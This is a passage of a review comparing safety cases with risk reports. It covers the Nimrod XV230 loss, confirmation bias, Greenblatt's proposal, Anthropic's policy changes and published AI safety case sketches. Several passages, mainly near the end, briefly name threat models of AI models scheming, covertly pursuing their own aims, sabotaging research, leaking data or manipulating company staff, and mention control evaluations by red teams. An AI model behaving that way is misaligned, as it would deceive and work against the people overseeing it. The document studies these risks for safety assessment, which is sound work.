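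The example is an outline whose evidence comes from published research on various models, so an executive could not use it to approve a particular system. It is more useful to engineers, because it prompts them to look for controls at every stage instead of relying on a test at the end.

It is uncertain how far developers could follow the York approach. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety from the start may be one of the hardest aims, given how developers make advanced models. Their approach also depends on knowing where people will use a system, but developers release general-purpose models for almost any use. The approach therefore suits the sepsis model better than it suits a public chatbot. Habli and colleagues suggest that designing for safety may be most promising in the products that people build around a general-purpose model.

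### Which benefits need a safety conclusion

Many of the benefits that supporters describe would not require a company to tell the public that its system is safe.

| Benefit | Could private analysis provide it? | Must the developer conclude that the system is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing hidden assumptions | Yes, though outsiders may find more | No |
| Combining different kinds of evidence | Yes | No |
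| Clearer thinking by researchers | Yes | No |
| Showing which research is missing | Partly, since other researchers need to see the gaps | No |
| Helping scientists, engineers and policymakers work together | No | Only for a policymaker's decision to allow the system |
| Putting the burden of proof on the developer | No | Yes, before the system can go ahead |

The first four benefits require a claim to test, but nobody has to endorse it. A team can write down "this system is safe", work out what would have to be true for the claim to hold, and decide that it is false. Clymer sees clearer thinking as the main benefit and thinks publishing a comprehensive safety case is currently more work than it is worth.

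A safety case places the burden of proof on the company, whereas a company that only keeps a private list of hazards can release the system whatever the list contains. But failing to show that the system is safe has consequences only if someone with the power to stop the release insists on it. A regulator could do this after reading the safety case in confidence, so even shifting the burden of proof does not strictly require publication.

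In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined 13 safety cases that clinical teams in English and Scottish hospitals had written about the care of particular groups of patients, and drew on 143 interviews. No regulator was involved, and the main readers were the hospitals' senior leaders. The teams found many hazards, with a median of 22 among the 11 safety cases that gave a number, and most teams introduced some controls. But the teams could not make an unambiguous claim of safety, backed by a strong argument, in any of the 13. One team reported 99 ways in which care could fail and called for a radical redesign.

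These safety cases still did some of both jobs. Staff learned new things about their own hospitals, and one team told its board that its processes were unsafe. Some teams hoped the document would win their leaders' attention and more resources. This gave them a reason to overstate the danger, so dropping the safety conclusion does not remove the temptation to exaggerate. Some leaders doubted that the documents added much to their existing risk registers.

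The hospital study does not prove that private analysis would have been enough. The programme required every team to make a safety claim, and the teams might have analysed their systems less carefully without that requirement. Liberati and colleagues also suggest that senior leaders may have felt less pressure to reduce the risks because there was no regulator. If people analyse their systems carefully only because they expect a demanding reviewer, some of the apparent benefits of private analysis depend on that reviewer.

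### Whether safety cases work

Like Sujan and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the lack of empirical evidence that safety cases work, and add that such evidence is hard to produce. They recommend that developers start writing safety cases now, but that decision-makers not rely on them until the methods are more robust. This advice implies that safety cases for AI can help engineers before they can support a release decision.

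The York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on safety cases, but in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) they also call the evidence for the method's value in older industries poor. They describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on existing literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They argue that, because any safety work costs money, researchers should ask whether, and in which circumstances, a safety case improves safety more than the alternatives would.

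Answering this from accident rates alone would take too long, so they propose spelling out how a safety case is meant to reduce accidents and checking each step. In their example, which concerns aircraft software, researchers would compare a safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an existing software standard requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers came to understand better how software failures cause danger. They would then use safety reports from five years of operation to see whether software caused fewer incidents.

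They expect the answer to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might make little difference to the braking software of a piloted airliner, which engineers know well, but might prevent incidents in an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the ground. Too much formal mathematics might do harm by making the argument harder to discuss. Since few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think close observation of real projects is more practical than experiments. The hospital study comes close to this, but it had no comparison group writing a different kind of document, and it gave little evidence on whether patients became safer.

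Experiments may be cheaper in AI than in aviation, because copying a model costs far less than building a second aircraft. Two teams could receive the same model and budget. One would write a safety case, the other would only list and test hazards, and a new red team would attack both systems. To test safety cases as advice, researchers could give executives either a safety case or a plain list of evidence about systems with known faults, and count how many faulty systems each group approved. If the team that wrote a safety case built the safer system, but executives who read safety cases approved more faulty ones, developers would have reason to write safety cases for their engineers and give executives something else.

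## The view that arguing for safety distorts the assessment

Critics of safety cases think that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence in its favour and stop looking for faults too early. They would therefore expect a team that writes a safety case to find fewer faults than a team that only lists and tests hazards. If they are right, engineers leave faults unrepaired, and executives receive a document that makes the system look safer than it is.

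### Leveson's critique

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, many people urged American regulators to adopt safety cases for offshore oil. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who advised the presidential commission on the disaster, studied the method and opposed it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe, so her criticism applies less to a document that weighs the evidence on both sides.

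Leveson attributes the distortion to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit a conclusion already chosen. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points out that someone can always produce evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. In the payments example, suppose the trial log shows that the program took eleven seconds to stop one payment and one second to stop each of the others. An engineer collecting support for the claim may blame a slow network, since the program did stop the payment, whereas an engineer looking for ways to steal money would want to know what happened during the extra ten seconds.

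Leveson (2014) thinks reviewers have the same bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety engineers about a newspaper article, she recalls a European regulator who said that systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations instead. When she asked how the officials could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. She also writes that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, but she gives no count.

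Wilkinson, who helped to set up the offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, accepts the point about bias in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* and replies that this is why both regimes rely on a regulator to challenge safety cases rigorously. Regulators need staff to do this. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

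Wilkinson also disputed some of Leveson's evidence. She had written that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, but he found no source for this and said that North Sea data did not support it. He thought she should have said more about a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify hazards better. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. However, the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have argued themselves into confidence would also perceive a benefit.

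Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past experience, and cites civil aviation's good record with them. In the same email discussion, Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias too. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same arguments about the same equipment to aviation authorities and to safety case regulators, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors worked. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that bias may come from judging evidence that a supplier has chosen, whatever form the document takes.

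### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province, Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, traced the causes back more than 30 years. The original design and later modifications had left fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. From the late 1990s the RAF flew its ageing Nimrods harder while repeatedly postponing their retirement, and a reorganisation and budget cuts distracted the Ministry of Defence.

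The safety case was the best opportunity to find the danger. The ministry outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss took part, and very few knew the document existed. The manufacturers handed it over as complete, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40% of the risks were still not properly resolved, including the one that destroyed XV230. The manufacturers had not dealt with the lack of fire suppression where the fuel and hot pipes met.

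Leveson's slides say that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's own account gives them less weight, treating the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors that combined over three decades. But he did say that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

### Separating advocacy from the other faults

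Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, and only some of them come from arguing for a conclusion. One way to tell which ones do is to imagine that the ministry had paid the same manufacturers for a neutral list of hazards, with no claim that the aircraft was safe.

| Fault | Main source | Would a neutral list have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors argued that the aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be | Advocacy | Probably |
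| Authors gave the answer that the customer or designer wanted | Advocacy and outsourcing | Partly, since the firm would still want to please its customer |
| Authors had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and did not consult its crews | Outsourcing | No |
| Documents were long and obscure, often to justify the invoice | Outsourcing and length | No |
| Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones | Length | No |
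| Authors described old aircraft as designed, ignoring their deterioration | Reliance on old paperwork | No |
| Auditors checked the process and not the substance | Poor review | No |

Most of the faults would have survived the change, so Nimrod is weaker evidence against advocacy than critics sometimes suggest. The 40% of risks without a proper resolution are harder to classify. An official who already believes that an aircraft is safe sees an open risk as unfinished paperwork, while one who treats the aircraft as unsafe until someone shows otherwise sees a reason to stop flying. A belief in safety may therefore have made the open risks easier to accept. But a reviewer could have found the fatal one by asking for a list of them, whatever the authors believed.

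### Writing for acceptance

Haddon-Cave noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Cullen had wanted safety cases mainly to assure the operators themselves, but he found that railway operators wrote them mainly to comply with the regulations. An operator with that aim has little reason to include anything that might make the regulator hesitate. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

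The railway signalling engineers Weits and Stanghellini describe a related problem in *Misuse of safety cases* (2019). They say that safety work should produce the material for the safety case, but that in practice the safety case often determines the work. Teams do the work that the document needs, when it needs it, and may leave other checks undone. This narrows the search for faults even if nobody interprets evidence unfairly. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson calls the extreme form a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe.

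Weits and Stanghellini add that approval can discourage repairs, because almost any later change means revising the safety case and having it assessed again. In one of their examples, a small error in calculating distances meant signallers could cancel a train's route by hand only if they knew no train was moving towards it. The restriction stayed in place for a long time because the project decided not to update the system. The safety case's value as advice depends on its describing exactly the system that assessors approved, and here that requirement discouraged a repair. Weits and Stanghellini acknowledge that they simplified and perhaps distorted their examples to make the point. They propose keeping safety records continuously up to date and treating the safety case as a short snapshot of them.

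Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, listed seven traps for authors of safety cases, which Haddon-Cave repeated. Some concern management, such as leaving the document on a shelf. These four bear on persuasion:

- In an "apologetic" safety case, the authors explain away a known weakness because redesigning the system would cost too much or cause political trouble.
- In an "approximation to the truth", they claim that they have dealt acceptably with every identified hazard and refer the reader to a log where the position is less tidy.
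- An "imbalance of skills" arises when a project has people who can build the argument but nobody able to challenge it.
- The "illusion of pictures" is the confidence that readers and authors draw from a large, colourful diagram, whatever the quality of the argument.

The first two traps involve a real conflict between rigour and persuasiveness, because a critic can point to the sentence at fault. "All hazards have been acceptably mitigated" is easier to approve than "we have dealt with 60% of the hazards", but in a case like Nimrod's the first claim would be false.

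### Counting fallacies in real safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in published safety cases. They found eight arguments from industries including rail, nuclear power and air traffic management, and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently marked every step that seemed faulty in each argument, then agreed on a joint list.

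| Safety case | Part examined | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3, of which 1 was later dropped | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

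The first safety case claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid, but three of its four reasons stated only that various parts of the training had been specified. The third safety case argued that the whole airspace would be safe if each region followed its rules. It didn't consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a controller in the next region, which could go wrong even if both followed their own region's rules.

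The study shows that faulty reasoning occurs in real safety cases, but not that advocacy caused it, because Greenwell and colleagues examined no neutral documents for comparison. They judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and both airspace documents were preliminary. The sample is very small, and the difference between two fallacies and 29 suggests that some writers avoid most of these errors even when arguing for safety.

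Only eight of the 45 fallacies appear in both reviewers' counts. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring error in the first safety case, while reviewer B marked every instance. But they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous, and only the reviewer with more training in logic found anything wrong with the waste store argument. A developer who relies on one reviewer to catch faulty reasoning may miss much of it.

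Researchers have also asked whether the way engineers draw an argument affects the bias. In Goal Structuring Notation, the top claim is usually that the system is safe, and Haddon-Cave warned that the diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument, which is a narrower question than whether it leads engineers to miss hazards.

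Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at York, suggested experiments to examine the critics' claim more directly. Researchers could test whether writing out the argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and whether reviewers find fewer errors after being led to expect a safe system. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

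### Renaming them "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave still called the method invaluable, but he recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases" to remind everyone that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. McDermid and Kelly, the York specialists whose concerns he shared, advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to show where more work was needed. Under that approach, the manufacturers would have had to include the Nimrod's open risks in their conclusion.

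His other recommendations mostly addressed the faults that did not come from advocacy. He wanted short, readable documents written inside the armed forces or by the military regulator, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, because they had knowledge that the manufacturers lacked. But people inside an air force would have their own incentive to find its aircraft safe, because the air force needs to use them.

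In its 2024 manual, the ministry still uses the old name, "safety case", and still asks for a "compelling" one, although it also tells teams to try to refute their own arguments. A new name might help if it changed what authors had to include, but an author can write "the risks are controlled" on as little evidence as "the system is safe". Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced AI control, has raised a similar worry about AI companies.

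### Making doubt part of the method

Supporters of safety cases have mostly responded by changing how people write them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that current practice can encourage confirmation bias, and recommends that writers also examine why the system may be unsafe. Rae similarly suggested that engineers ask which tests would reveal the problem if the system lacked the properties it needs.

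The simplest way to do this is to record defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise authors to search for them vigorously and record how they resolved each one. A later reviewer can then see which doubts the authors considered and concentrate on the rest. In the payments example, the missing euros would stay on the record alongside the result of the new trial. However, the authors choose the defeaters. A team that believes in its system may think of doubts it can easily answer, and a long list of answered doubts can itself be persuasive.

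Another approach, eliminative argumentation, starts from the opposite claim. The company would begin with "money can reach an unapproved account", list every way this could happen, and use evidence to rule out each one. Its confidence would depend on how many ways it had ruled out. This makes the company look for faults, but the list will omit any failure that nobody thought of. The author must also decide when the evidence is enough to rule something out, and may decide too soon if they want to finish.

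Bloomfield and Rushby include both ideas in Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used to assess confidence in an AI safety case. Each step of the argument should be deductive. Authors must separately justify any move from what they measured, such as 500 stopped payments, to what they claim, such as that the program stops all bad payments.

Assurance 2.0 also requires safety-case writers to consider how much each result should raise their confidence, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the payment program works in euros. A clean trial in pounds is equally likely either way, so the reviewer should stay at 50%, however many payments the trial included. If a clean trial in euros is 99% likely when the program works and 10% likely when it does not, the reviewer should move to about 91%. An advocate could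 list both trials as support for the claim, but only the euro trial should raise the reviewer's confidence. Someone still has to estimate these probabilities, and a biased assessor might set the 10% too low.

Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with reasoning and long experience of critical systems, but they give no measurements showing that it reduces bias. Barrett and colleagues' trial does not show whether it reduces bias either, because they studied how to estimate confidence and did not compare assessors who used the method with assessors who did not. The method makes some errors easier to see, including missing evidence and reasons that do not support the claim, both of which Greenwell and colleagues found often. It is still unknown whether people who use the method look harder for faults.

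### A separate team with the opposite task

Another remedy is to have someone else attack the argument, since people may find it hard to attack one they have spent months building. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "counter-cases", which argue that the system is not safe. One team would write the safety case, a second would write the counter-case from the same evidence, and the decision-maker would read both. The second team has no reason to protect the first team's work, and its success depends on finding what the first team missed.

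Some industries already do something similar. According to Peter Bishop, a specialist at the British safety consultancy Adelard, UK nuclear regulators require checks, independent of the supplier, that could in principle overturn the claim that a system is acceptable. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for cars and other safety-critical products, cites some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, and has traditionally prepared two arguments for each assurance case. A control evaluation divides the work in a similar way, since the red team succeeds by causing the harm that the developer hopes to rule out.

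The opposing team may also be biased, since people rewarded for finding danger may exaggerate it. An executive who reads two one-sided documents still has to decide between them. The opposing team can also fail if it has less time, access or standing than the team that wrote the safety case. A weak counter-case may be worse than none, because the developer can then claim that the safety case survived a challenge.

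The most suggestive evidence for giving people the opposite task comes from Leveson's own work. Assessors who were not advocates for a new American missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that the project delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of these scenarios every component did what its designers intended, so a list of component failures would have missed them. But the assessors also used a new method that Leveson had developed, and no second team used it while trying to show that the system was safe, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the opposite task and how much from a better method.

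## The view that companies should report risks instead of arguing for safety

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that AI companies publish the evidence for and against serious risk, with or without a verdict. A company that pays a second team to attack its safety case still has a first team arguing that its system is safe, and Greenblatt would drop the first team's task. The resulting report would be a different document from the safety case, which Haddon-Cave wanted only to rename.

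### What the report would contain

Greenblatt's report would cover the risk of catastrophe at one company, now and in the near future, and the worst problems with the company's way of managing it. The authors would record:

- how well the company kept its own safety commitments
- incidents, such as a model misbehaving, a security breach, or a mistake that could cause more harm if nobody corrected it
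- interviews with employees about the risks and about what future models might be able to do
- dangers that the company has too little evidence to rule out.

Readers of the report should then have all the significant information they need to estimate the risk themselves, including information that only insiders had before. Its writers have to interpret the evidence a little to choose what matters, but Greenblatt would not require them to say how high the risk is.

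In the payments example, the finance director would learn from a risk report that the program stopped all 500 trial payments, that none of them was in euros, and that one took eleven seconds to stop. The report might also quote a clerk who thinks colleagues share the password to the list of approved accounts. The clerk's remark would be easy to leave out of a safety case, because it supports none of the claims.

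### Reasons for preferring it

Greenblatt does not expect companies to write sound safety cases for the most serious risks. For a very capable model, a strong case would need security good enough to stop the best state hackers, and good evidence that the model was not scheming. Greenblatt doubts that companies will have either in time if such models arrive within a few years. In that case, readers would learn more from the underlying evidence than from an argument that doesn't work.

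Greenblatt also expects companies to proceed even when the argument for safety fails. A safety case is supposed to stop a company from proceeding unless the argument succeeds. If the company will proceed regardless, the safety case's conclusion mainly affects how the company looks. Greenblatt's third reason is similar to Leveson's: arguing for safety biases the people writing the case, and the pressure to look good makes that bias worse. Greenblatt concedes that people writing a risk report may also feel pressure to play down problems, but they at least have to look for the strongest arguments on both sides.

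Some evidence for the second and third reasons comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, doubts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down much because of such a policy. Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, but does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

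Greenblatt thinks the distortion is worse because a failed argument would not stop the company, but Karnofsky says staff at Anthropic felt pressure because the policy implied that it would, or would at least slow the company down at great cost. Both can be true, since a company has reason to slant a document that affects its reputation and more reason to slant one that could halt its work. But Karnofsky's explanation is a problem for anyone who wants safety cases to constrain companies, because the more an unfavourable answer would hurt a company, the harder it is to get an honest one.

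### Who has to prove what

Greenblatt's post also sets out the main argument against the proposal, which is that a developer that cannot show its model is safe should not go ahead, and accepting a report that need not reach a conclusion drops this requirement. The objection is also political, because evidence about powerful AI will probably be thin, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. The same evidence may be described as "the company cannot show that its model is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, or as "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like a reason to continue.

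For most of a year, Anthropic could not show whether the biological weapons risk from its models was low or high. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the new policy that passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. While a model is in what Anthropic calls this "zone of ambiguity", the decision depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof.

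Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but predicts that if reformers insisted on safety cases, developers would write bad ones, and complaints about their quality would not persuade anyone to take strong action. Employees would also be less likely to look for evidence of danger. Greenblatt would still have developers admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. Developers might also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. Greenblatt thinks outside groups should object when a developer cannot show safety, but would probably save the loudest campaigning until the risks are high or the evidence of danger is compelling.

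Anthropic's handling of biological weapons risk counts partly against this prediction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stricter safeguards for a model unless staff could show that it was not dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025 they could not show this, so the burden of proof led Anthropic to adopt the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. But Anthropic says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The next level might have required a pause, perhaps for years, and the company rewrote the policy before it had decided that any model had reached that level. Anthropic therefore kept to the burden of proof while doing so was manageable, which is roughly what Greenblatt would expect.

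The prediction that safety cases will be bad is a weaker argument for risk reports, because risk reports can be bad too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The claim that risk reports bring out evidence of danger has better support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used its August 2026 report to disclose incidents and correct an earlier risk rating. Nobody knows whether the same staff would have disclosed less in a safety case.

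Greenblatt's reply has a drawback that the post does not discuss at length. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic cannot show that risks are low but also cannot yet convince others that they are high. If campaigners wait for compelling evidence, they may stay fairly quiet for most of that period, which is when a burden of proof would matter most.

### The political case for risk reports

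Joshua Clymer agrees that risk reports are the better choice in the near term, for mostly political reasons. Safety cases take more work and set a stricter requirement for AI development to proceed. In the nuclear industry they can run to hundreds of pages and be reviewed very slowly, and Clymer thinks Americans have good reason not to want that burden. The method is also most popular in Europe, whose approach to regulation has a bad reputation in American politics. Clymer suggests that people in the United States avoid the term and say something like "risk assessments" instead.

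These are reasons to think that companies and legislators will accept risk reports, but they don't show that the reports will be accurate. People who want the burden of proof on developers would also see the restrictive gate as an advantage of safety cases. The two sides agree about what a gate does but disagree about whether one could be adopted, so a change in the politics could settle the argument, whereas more thought about document design could not.

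### From an "affirmative case" to periodic reports

Anthropic has tried both approaches. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This was a safety case limited to risks from models with harmful goals of their own. It would identify the most pressing of those risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

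Anthropic never decided that a model had crossed that threshold, but it found the threshold harder and harder to apply. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely only on a subjective judgement about the threshold. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, while maintaining that the model did not require an affirmative case, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

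Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. GovAI points out that Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case, although Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at that stage. Version 3 also dropped the implied commitment to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low.

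Karnofsky's explanation for the change is similar to one Greenblatt might give. The premise of a safety case is that the company has met some standard, while a risk report only has to describe the current level of risk, however high it is. Staff should find it easier to be honest when an unwelcome conclusion carries no severe penalty. On this account, the penalty did more harm than the document's format, since Karnofsky writes that risk reports would have been under the same distorting pressure in the old policy, with staff constantly having to argue that the company was within its own limits.

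Karnofsky would still recommend safety cases if governments wanted to keep the risks low. Developers would have to make the case to a regulator that their models are safe, much as drug companies do for medicines in the United States. On this view, a safety case is suited to a regulator that can refuse approval, while a company acting alone should write a risk report. Greenblatt and Clymer could probably accept most of this position.

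### What the policy text requires

Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, each report covers every model that the public can use, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, the authors describe what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how well these work, and then assess the remaining risk. Anthropic also promises to investigate "the case for risk" and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its contribution look small.

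The policy meets some of Greenblatt's conditions and not others.

| Feature | Greenblatt's design | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Ideally outsiders working inside the company | The company's own experts, with approval by the chief executive and one other officer |
| Verdict on the level of risk | Optional | Compulsory |
| Broken commitments | Included | Missed safety goals and noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the last report |
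| Incidents | Included | Only where they bear on the safeguards or the risk analysis |
| Staff views | Interviews in the report | Comments on the draft, which go to executives and the board |
| Redactions | Narrow published rules, with outsiders checking each decision | Published reasons, but the list is open-ended; the company discloses each redaction |
| Outside review | Part of every full report | Compulsory only in some cases |

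Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request one. Karnofsky defends not requiring review sooner on the grounds that outside review is new, that few organisations are both expert and free of ties to Anthropic, and that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer.

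Greenblatt was also willing to delay the full version of the proposal, for example until AI made algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. A commenter on the forum copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* asked how anyone would measure that, and warned that companies could use a vague trigger to put off the reports for a long time. Anthropic has since had similar trouble with its research threshold, which it revised in April and July 2026. In the July version, it acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company should not be the only one deciding whether its own review is due.

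### Whether the advocacy has gone

Anthropic's risk reports still argue for a conclusion. The section on misalignment in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a heading, "Claims and core argument", above numbered claims such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Limitations and an overall assessment come later. The structure is similar to that of a safety case. An earlier report, on Claude Mythos Preview, concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Authors could omit the comparison with previous models from a safety case, since it doesn't help to show that the model meets a standard. The claim that the risk is very low is a safety claim, and readers should ask for the same evidence for it as they would in a safety case.

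In one respect the new form gives an advocate more freedom. A safety case can fail, because it has to show that the risk is below some limit. The rewritten policy removed that standard but still requires an argument about whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. A company that believes strongly in its mission can find large benefits to set against almost any risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

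Three features of Greenblatt's design would make the difference between the two documents more than a matter of form.

The simplest option is to leave out the verdict. Authors who don't have to defend a verdict of "very low" risk have one less reason to explain away the evidence against it. But they can still mislead by choosing what to include, and an executive who has to decide will ask for a verdict anyway, perhaps from someone who knows less. It may be enough to require only what Greenblatt wants, a plain statement of whether the company can still make a convincing case for safety. People who want companies to bear the burden of proof also need that statement.

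Outside authors would do more, because they gain nothing when the company looks safe. In Greenblatt's ideal version, they would work inside the company with the same access as employees but outside its chain of command, and the public would know their names. Greenblatt is not certain that outsiders would do better than staff at the companies with stronger safety teams, and worries that employees might share less information with people who could publish it. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access. Its own staff still draft the risk reports under the July policy.

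A published redaction policy matters because readers can't weigh evidence they don't know exists. Greenblatt would let companies redact intellectual property that has little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information, but would have them flag any redaction that makes the risk harder to judge. Anthropic asked METR and an internal team to comment on the redactions in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), and it now discloses every redaction. But its reasons for redacting include protecting "other confidential business information", which could cover a great deal of evidence about risk.

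The other two depend on outside authorship. If only employees have seen all the evidence, the public has to take the company's word that a report without a verdict is complete and that the redactions are harmless. Outside reviewers with full access could check both, but they would start from a draft in which employees had already decided what was worth mentioning.

Requiring companies to report risks would leave open what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that American law require regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes the authority to block risky models. If an agency had to find compelling evidence of danger before blocking a model, a model with inconclusive evidence would go ahead. If the developer had to satisfy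 the agency first, the model would wait, and the developer would need to write something very like a safety case.

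## Government institutes, companies and nonprofits as co-authors of safety case sketches

An agency that required safety cases from developers would need to know what a good one looks like, and it could start from the sketches researchers have published since 2024. Staff at AISI, the UK government institute, helped write most of them. AISI also tests companies' models, so it may one day have to judge safety cases modelled on sketches it helped write.

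### Who wrote the sketches

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues described how a developer could argue that a model is not skilled enough at hacking to make cyberattacks much worse. In the same month, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) dealt with models that might covertly pursue their own aims. Anthropic also published three short sketches that year.

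*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is about an AI system working as a researcher that might sabotage its own company's work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers an assistant that might help an amateur cause large-scale harm. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) covers models that might manipulate the staff of the company that built them.

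| Sketch | Date | Authors' employers | Risk covered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability | November 2024 | GovAI (three authors), AISI (four) | A model helping people to carry out cyberattacks | Tests of hacking skill, expert advice |
| Scheming | November 2024 | Apollo Research and others | A model covertly pursuing its own aims | Tests of whether the model can scheme, cause harm or get round safeguards |
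| Anthropic's three sketches | 2024 | Anthropic | Sabotage by a model inside the company | Study of the model's internal workings, control measures, analysis of incentives |
| Control | January 2025 | AISI, Redwood Research | An AI agent leaking a company's sensitive data | Results of a red team exercise |
| Debate | May 2025 | AISI (all four authors, one also at GovAI and one at New York University) | An AI agent sabotaging research | Theory about training, with some experiments |
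| Misuse safeguards | May 2025 | Redwood Research, MATS, MIT, AISI | Amateurs using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm | Red team results, expert judgement, a numerical model of risk |
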